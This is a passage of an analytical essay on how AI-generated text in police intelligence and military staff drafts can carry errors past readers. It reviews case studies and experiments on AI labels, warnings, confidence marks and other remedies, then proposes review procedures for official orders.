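The region's elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the force to account, also had the evidence and did not act on it. He told Parliament that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account. Similarly, people in some of the experiments opened a source and still gave the wrong answer.

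On 26 August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, but the notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The watchdog also says that the report of 24 October underpinned the ban, whereas Cooke dates the original decision to 16 October. The two accounts would be compatible if the watchdog meant that the report helped to keep the ban in place, but it does not say so in its announcement.

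The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, recommends quality checks on intelligence products made with AI and says members of safety advisory groups should declare when they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The force has barred AI from similar intelligence work. A ban would have kept out the invented match, but not an officer's assumption that 5,000 police had been in Amsterdam. Sending the force's whole report through the intelligence unit might have caught both errors.

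### Threat groups without evidence

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their drafting errors, so the closest example comes from an analyst working alone in cyber threat intelligence, which tries to work out who is behind attacks on computer systems. Analysts in this field are supposed to use structured techniques that limit their biases, but these take a group of trained people a long time. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Robin Dimyanoglu (2026) describes building a team of AI agents as a weekend project. The agents' reports included threat groups (sets of hackers that analysts believe work together) that did not appear in the evidence the agents had collected.

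A threat group's name makes an attribution look finished because it suggests that somebody matched the attack's tools and methods to those of a known group. A model can name a group without doing this matching, just as it can write B2 after a report that nobody has graded. Dimyanoglu could compare the report with the collected evidence, but a customer who received only the report might take the name as its best-supported part.

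This was one person's project, and an agency would presumably put more work into its own system. The project shows that the error can happen, which is useful for anyone designing a review, but it isn't evidence that the error is common or that readers would miss it.

In June 2026 the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a research note raising a similar concern, that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. According to the note, models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong, and an analyst who is short of time may accept them uncritically. Analysts who share the results may then spread an illusion of understanding. The note argues this without an experiment or a count of errors, so it is another reason to test the idea but not further evidence that it is true.

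The note also suggests that a model may influence the analyst before there is a draft to check, by shaping how the analyst frames the problem. The officers at Fort Polk may have been partly affected in this way. They devised the plan themselves, but only after AI tools had picked out tasks and constraints from the division's order and drafted a structured mission analysis, which the staff reviewed and refined. An analyst who starts by asking a model for hypotheses has no earlier view of their own to compare with the answer.

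### Two failures from before language models

Official formatting concealed weak evidence long before AI could draft reports. In early February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the British government gave journalists a dossier on how Iraq hid its weapons. Officials working for the prime minister's head of communications had compiled it, copying much of it without credit from published articles. One article, by the doctoral student Ibrahim al-Marashi, dealt largely with the period around the 1991 Gulf War. The officials also changed some of the wording. For example, al-Marashi had written that Iraqi intelligence was aiding "opposition groups" in hostile countries, but they wrote that it was supporting "terrorist organisations".

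According to its introduction, the dossier drew on several sources, including intelligence material. Tony Blair, the prime minister, described it to Parliament as "further intelligence". The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in July 2003 that he had inadvertently misrepresented its status, because nobody had told him where the text came from. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that the government had published the agencies' material without consulting them, when it should have consulted them first.

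In both this case and the Birmingham case, people who wanted to argue for a position assembled a document outside the usual intelligence procedure, made the evidence sound stronger than it was, and passed the result to a senior figure who did not know its origin. Only one of the cases involved a language model, which supports the inquiries' emphasis on bias and procedure.

The copying came to light because Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge academic, recognised the text. The dossier had even reproduced mistakes in al-Marashi's punctuation and grammar, which were evidence of where the words had come from. A model asked to rewrite the same articles would have corrected the grammar and changed the sentences, leaving the claims just as old but much harder to trace.

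The other case concerns the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence report for the American president. The WMD Commission, which examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in March 2005 on why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq. It found that the Brief and a similar daily report for other senior officials were, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the long estimate of October 2002. Their attention-grabbing headlines and constant repetition gave the impression that many reports confirmed one another, when there were very few sources. In some cases the agencies passed on a claim to policymakers but not the later information that cast doubt on it.

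The briefs were genuine, and trained analysts had written them for their most important reader. Readers could tell fairly well from the format who had produced a brief, but it told them little about how much evidence supported a particular headline. Repetition may have added to the effect, since people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before. But the commission inferred the impression from the briefs themselves and did not measure what their readers believed. It also put most of the blame on poor collection and analysis, and better wording would not have made a fabricator's claims true.

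The reader of a daily brief also has little chance to check it. A president cannot call an informant and has to rely on the agencies to report how many sources there are. If a model wrote the headlines, the agencies could still do so, but only if someone kept count of the sources as the summaries multiplied.

### Errors that nobody reports

A case report can show that a kind of error happens. It can also show how the error passed through an institution and which safeguard failed, as the Birmingham inquiries did with the intelligence unit. It cannot show how often such errors occur, because what becomes public depends on what people notice and choose to publish.

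Suppose models put 1,000 false statements into a headquarters' drafts over a year. Reviewers catch 900 and correct them without leaving a record. People later discover 20 of the remaining 100, and 2 of those reach the press. The public would know of only the two false statements that reached the press, both of which reviewers missed, and might conclude that nobody checks the drafts, even though reviewers caught 90% of the false statements.

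The brigade's account has the opposite bias, because the captains could list only the errors that the staff had caught. For example, a battalion may have received an order with the wrong time, reached its position by a different route and never learned of the mistake.

The errors in public cases are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be easy to disprove and to describe in a headline, like an invented football match. A travel time that is 40 minutes too short is harder to notice, since the people it delays may blame the traffic. Errors in classified reports are even less likely to become public, because outsiders cannot read them. Cases also become public late. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated in the American military in spring 2026, but CNN did not cover it until September.

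Public cases are an especially poor guide to the effect of official formatting because almost every staff document has it. If 95% of a headquarters' documents follow the official format, about 95% of its failures will involve official-looking documents even if the format has no effect on readers. Measuring the effect of formatting would also require the failure rate among plain documents, which no inquiry has reported.

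A headquarters could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them read the same draft separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. If the first reviewer finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* ÷ *c*

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors in the draft, the total is 10 ÷ (2/3), or 15. Together the two found 14, so they probably missed one.

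The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The second assumption may fail for polished text. If the draft contained ten more errors so plausible that neither reviewer would question them, the estimate would still be 15, but the true total would be 25. A headquarters could find some of those ten only by comparing the order with something outside it, such as a log of when each unit arrived.

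## Tests of ways to keep readers checking

A headquarters that wants reviewers to check a draft against other sources could put a notice on the whole document, mark the claims most likely to be wrong, or change what reviewers have to do before they approve it. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly on members of the public judging headlines, puzzles or products, but few of the studies recorded whether people checked anything.

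### Warnings and "AI-generated" labels

A label is the easiest remedy to apply. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first study, people saw 16 news headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, about equally for true and false headlines. The label had a similar effect when it was wrongly applied to headlines written by people. Labelling false headlines "false" had more than three times the effect.

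The label therefore made readers a little more sceptical without helping them decide which headlines to doubt. Its effect also depended on what they thought it meant. In the second study, the label had no statistically significant effect on people who learned that "AI-generated" meant AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Most model-written staff drafts fit that description, so an accurate label might change very little.

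Warnings can also change what people think of AI without changing how they respond to a particular text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), Americans read a misleading ChatGPT article claiming that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. This lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their opinions about as much as it did those of people who had no warning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no significant effect on either measure.

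A second experiment used an article with invented experts and statistics. A longer warning again lowered trust but had no statistically significant effect on reliance (p = .071). A 77-word correction after the article reduced its influence, though not significantly more than the warning did. The article had no measurable influence on people who received both.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. An officer who distrusts AI but has only the paragraph with the 0515 arrival can't check that time either, because the paragraph gives no distance or speed. A correction would help, but somebody has to find the error first.

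In a study of 1,601 Americans, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found that people retained 17% less information from public health messages that disclosed the use of AI at the start. Units have to remember their orders, so a label that distracted them could also cause mistakes.

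### Labels and source-checking

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, used a measure closer to checking. Participants read short news articles and could spend a token, from what they believed was a limited supply, to reveal each article's source. Some notices about AI use were one line long. Others described the steps in which AI had helped, stated that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

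| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles for which people revealed the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in the news outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

People revealed more sources when they saw a notice, but their rated trust in the outlet hardly changed. In interviews, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they had spent a token out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust.

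Everyone read the articles without notices first, so people may have revealed more sources later because they were used to the tokens or wanted to use them up, rather than because of the notices. Eight said they used a token because they had reached the last article. Each token also revealed only the source's headline and its publisher's logo, which is too little to check a claim against.

Prajod and colleagues started with 40 participants and excluded six who had missed or not read a notice in at least one session, though they had been told to read it. In an office, where nobody gives such instructions, a notice would probably have less effect. Six participants thought people would skip the detailed version, and some compared it to cookie notices that people accept without reading.

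### A border for machine-made intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the American government, puts a more elaborate notice on some of its products. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director when it announced the notice, described a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills in these details for each product.

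Readers usually infer from official formatting that an analyst did the work. The border is also official formatting, but it marks products that no analyst made. Whitworth said the bordered products had not been "touched by human hands", and that commanders should know this so they could assess the risk and ask more questions.

The agency could measure whether they do by counting the questions it receives about products with and without the border. Breaking Defense mentions no such measurement, and an outside test would be difficult because the agency would not release the template or its full wording. The detailed notice in the token experiment is roughly comparable because it also listed the steps AI had performed. But it stated that a human had reviewed the article, which is close to the opposite of what the border states.

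A border could also make products without one look safer than they are. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether false or true. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims posted with unlabelled, human-made images. Participants seem to have judged the label instead of the claim. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may depend on the material.

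A rule that covered only wholly machine-made products would leave the 0515 order without a border, because a planner wrote the notes for it. A reader used to seeing the border might then take its absence as a sign that a person had worked out the arrival time.

### Colour marks on individual numbers

A notice on the whole document doesn't help the reader decide which line to check. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested marks on individual numbers, after a first experiment showed that readers could badly need them. In that first experiment, ninety Americans chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used GPT-3.5.

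People using the model took 1.6 minutes, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine, and were about as accurate on the four easy comparisons. The fifth comparison included a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. On that comparison, 93% of people using the search engine chose the right car, compared with 47% of those using the model. All 24 people who got accurate replies from the model chose correctly. The other 27 got wrong replies, and all of them chose the wrong car without querying the figures. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

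In the second experiment, 120 people used an older model, GPT-3. For some of them, software coloured a measurement red if the model had given its main digits a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also coloured the remaining measurements green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

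The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who saw colours and had asked the model for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 followed up on an easy question and 15 of 31 on the difficult one. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did so. This is better evidence for a remedy than a general fall in trust would be, because the extra checking happened mostly where the model was wrong.

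Checking also worked unusually well in this experiment, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison. Asking again therefore usually produced the right answer. A planner who asks the same model about the 0515 arrival may get 0515 again, and would do better to recalculate the time from the notes. People who saw the marks took some extra time, and over 40% of them still chose the wrong car.

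Numbers are a sensible place for such marks in an order, because units depend on times, distances and grid references. But the wrong time, 0515, would be marked in red only if the model's confidence in those digits had been low. Otherwise, the two-colour version would show it in green.

### When a confidence score does harm

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that also gave numerical confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores, which matched how often the advice was right, improved people's accuracy by 20%. Badly calibrated scores improved it by only 2%, which could be due to chance.

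People tended to accept wrong advice when the system gave it a high confidence score, and to reject correct advice when the score was low. They also found the system more useful when it expressed more confidence, so users' ratings would be a poor way for a headquarters to choose between tools.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that only 26% of the group shown AI confidence scores that were too high recognised this. That group's rate of misuse, or following the AI when it was wrong, was 41%, compared with 28% in the group shown well-calibrated scores.

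Good calibration is also not enough. If 80% of a model's claims are right and it scores every claim at 80%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help readers choose which claims to check.

The earlier example of staff drafts, with 20 wrong claims in 100, shows when it is worth checking the claims that software marks as doubtful. Suppose the software marks 20 claims, and the reader spends 4 minutes checking each one and loses 30 minutes to every error among the unmarked claims.

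| | Good marks | Poor marks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims among the 20 marked | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong claims among the 80 unmarked | 8 | 14 |
| Chance that an unmarked claim is wrong | 10% | 17.5% |
| Time lost by checking only marked claims | 320 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Time lost by checking every claim | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |

A reader who trusts the marks saves 80 minutes if they are good but loses 100 minutes if they are poor, even though the poor marks still fall on claims that are more likely to be wrong than the unmarked ones. A page with good marks would look like a page with poor ones, so a headquarters has to measure how many errors the marks miss before it tells anyone to rely on them.

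### Three changes to the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies in a trial with 400 people. Participants answered two law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice on the reasoning questions to be wrong about half the time.

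One group saw the model's advice unchanged. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning but not the final answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

The table covers the reasoning questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Advice | Followed it when it was no help | Rejected it when it was right |
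|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both reduced overreliance. They also seemed to make people reject more good advice, though those increases could be due to chance. If we take the figures at face value, highlighting improves decisions only when the advice is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. For withholding the answer, the threshold is about 70%. With advice that was right 80% of the time, both would do more harm than good.

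The reminder is the only remedy that seemed to reduce both kinds of mistake, which is surprising because ChatGPT's disclaimer had no effect on readers of the economics article. One possible reason for the difference is that people in this trial had already worked out an answer, so when reminded to verify the advice, they could compare it with their own. The evidence is weak, though. The overall improvement was statistically significant on the reasoning questions (p = .04) but not on the jars, and it was one of 36 comparisons, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

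In the jar test, withholding the last step of the calculation reduced the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. It nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. The reminder took little extra time.

On the reasoning questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor substitute for asking what they compared the draft with. The trial measured reliance rather than checking, because the researchers asked people not to consult anything else.

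### Options for an official draft

The remedies below are proposals for staff work. The experiments described here tested related changes, but none tested these remedies in an operations order or intelligence report.

| Proposal | What the reviewer of the 0515 order would see | Closest tested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain draft form | "UNCHECKED: 1st Battalion leaves ELM 0400, arrives OAK 0515" | Labels |
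| Claims beside sources | "Arrives 0515", next to "42 km at 20 km/h, leaving 0400" from the notes | Source links and the evidence panel |
| Blank fields | "Arrive at Assembly Area OAK at ____" | Withheld answers |
| Restored hedges | "Arrives 0515, from an estimated speed; route not driven" | First-person hedges |

**Plain draft form.** A headquarters could forbid staff to put a model's text into the official template until someone has checked its claims. Official formatting would then be a sign of accuracy again. If 20 of 100 claims are wrong and checkers find 18 of them, 98% of the claims in finished orders will be right, compared with 80% in plain drafts.

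The rule works only if the check comes after the last rewrite. If someone checks the planner's notes and then asks a model to format them, an error like the 0515 arrival would look official. Ordinary software should copy the approved words into the template instead.

Plain text can be easy to read, so this remedy differs from hard-to-read type. But an unfamiliar layout would slow officers down somewhat, and standard headings help them notice a missing medical plan or radio frequency. The draft could keep the five headings and leave out the detailed numbering and signature block. Classified drafts would still need their markings, which readers may take as a sign of quality. If staff began pasting unchecked text into the template to meet a deadline, the template would mislead readers more than before, because the rule would now give them a reason to trust it.

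A reviewer could receive a table that puts each important claim next to the words or figures it came from. Readers often leave links unopened, but the table puts the source in front of them. If a draft gives an arrival time 75 minutes after departure and the table shows "42 km at 20 km/h" beside it, a reader who does the sum will find that the trip takes just over two hours. Some readers may still accept the error, since readers in an earlier experiment often accepted answers that contradicted their own explanations.

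The table's main benefit would be faster checks. If it cut a check from 4 minutes to 1, checking would save time whenever the chance of error exceeded 3.3%, instead of 13.3%. If someone had to spend 2 minutes preparing each row, the threshold would be 10%. For an order with 60 important claims, preparing the table would take two hours and checking the claims would take one, so a headquarters might limit the table to times, places and quantities.

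A model could prepare the table faster, but it might invent an extract or choose one that only seems to support the claim. Software that copies extracts directly from the notes would prevent invented ones. A full column of sources could also reassure people who never read it. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same risk with their evidence panel, where readers might stop reading the text and start "scanning for the green bar". They suggest occasionally making people check a claim by hand. Their prototype took 17 to 26 seconds to assess an answer, which is too slow for a conversation but acceptable for an order.

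**Blank fields.** The model could leave every arrival time blank for an officer to calculate from the distance and speed, which would give 0606. The rule should cover whole categories, such as times and grid references, because a model that had to identify unverified entries itself might leave 0515 in place.

In the jar experiment, people could ignore the unfinished calculation and keep their own estimate. An officer cannot issue an order with a blank arrival time, so the work is harder to avoid. At 4 minutes each, ten blanks would take 40 minutes, and another unit might be waiting for one of the times. A hurried officer could also ask a chatbot for the number, and the completed field would then look as if someone had done the calculation. Recording the distance and speed beside the time would make a skipped calculation easier to spot.

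Under a similar rule, reviewers would write down a rough arrival time before opening the draft. Someone who expects the battalion shortly after 0600 is more likely to question a draft that puts its arrival at 0515. All participants in the trial by Bo and colleagues gave their own answer first, so the trial cannot show how much this helps.

**Restored hedges.** When a model drafts from notes or a recorded briefing, software could list each expression of doubt in the original and ask the planner to keep, resolve or delete it. Hedges that express a real doubt should be more useful than the randomly placed ones that helped people with medical questions, but the experiment with those questions did not test this.

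Restoring a hedge adds only a few words, but too many hedges would clutter an order, which needs to be clear. They could appear only in the reviewer's copy. If a model learned to add "estimated" to every number, reviewers could no longer use the word to identify the uncertain ones. Reviewers might also stop checking claims without hedges if the hedges proved reliable.

The hedge is also a weak defence against the error in the example. A reviewer who reads that the speed is an estimate might allow for a ten-minute delay and miss the faulty arithmetic. The hedge would be more useful if the draft gave the correct time of 0606, because the calculation would then pass every check even though nobody had driven the road. At 15 km/h the battalion would not arrive until 0648, and a commander who knew the speed was uncertain could send someone to drive the route or schedule the handover for 0700.
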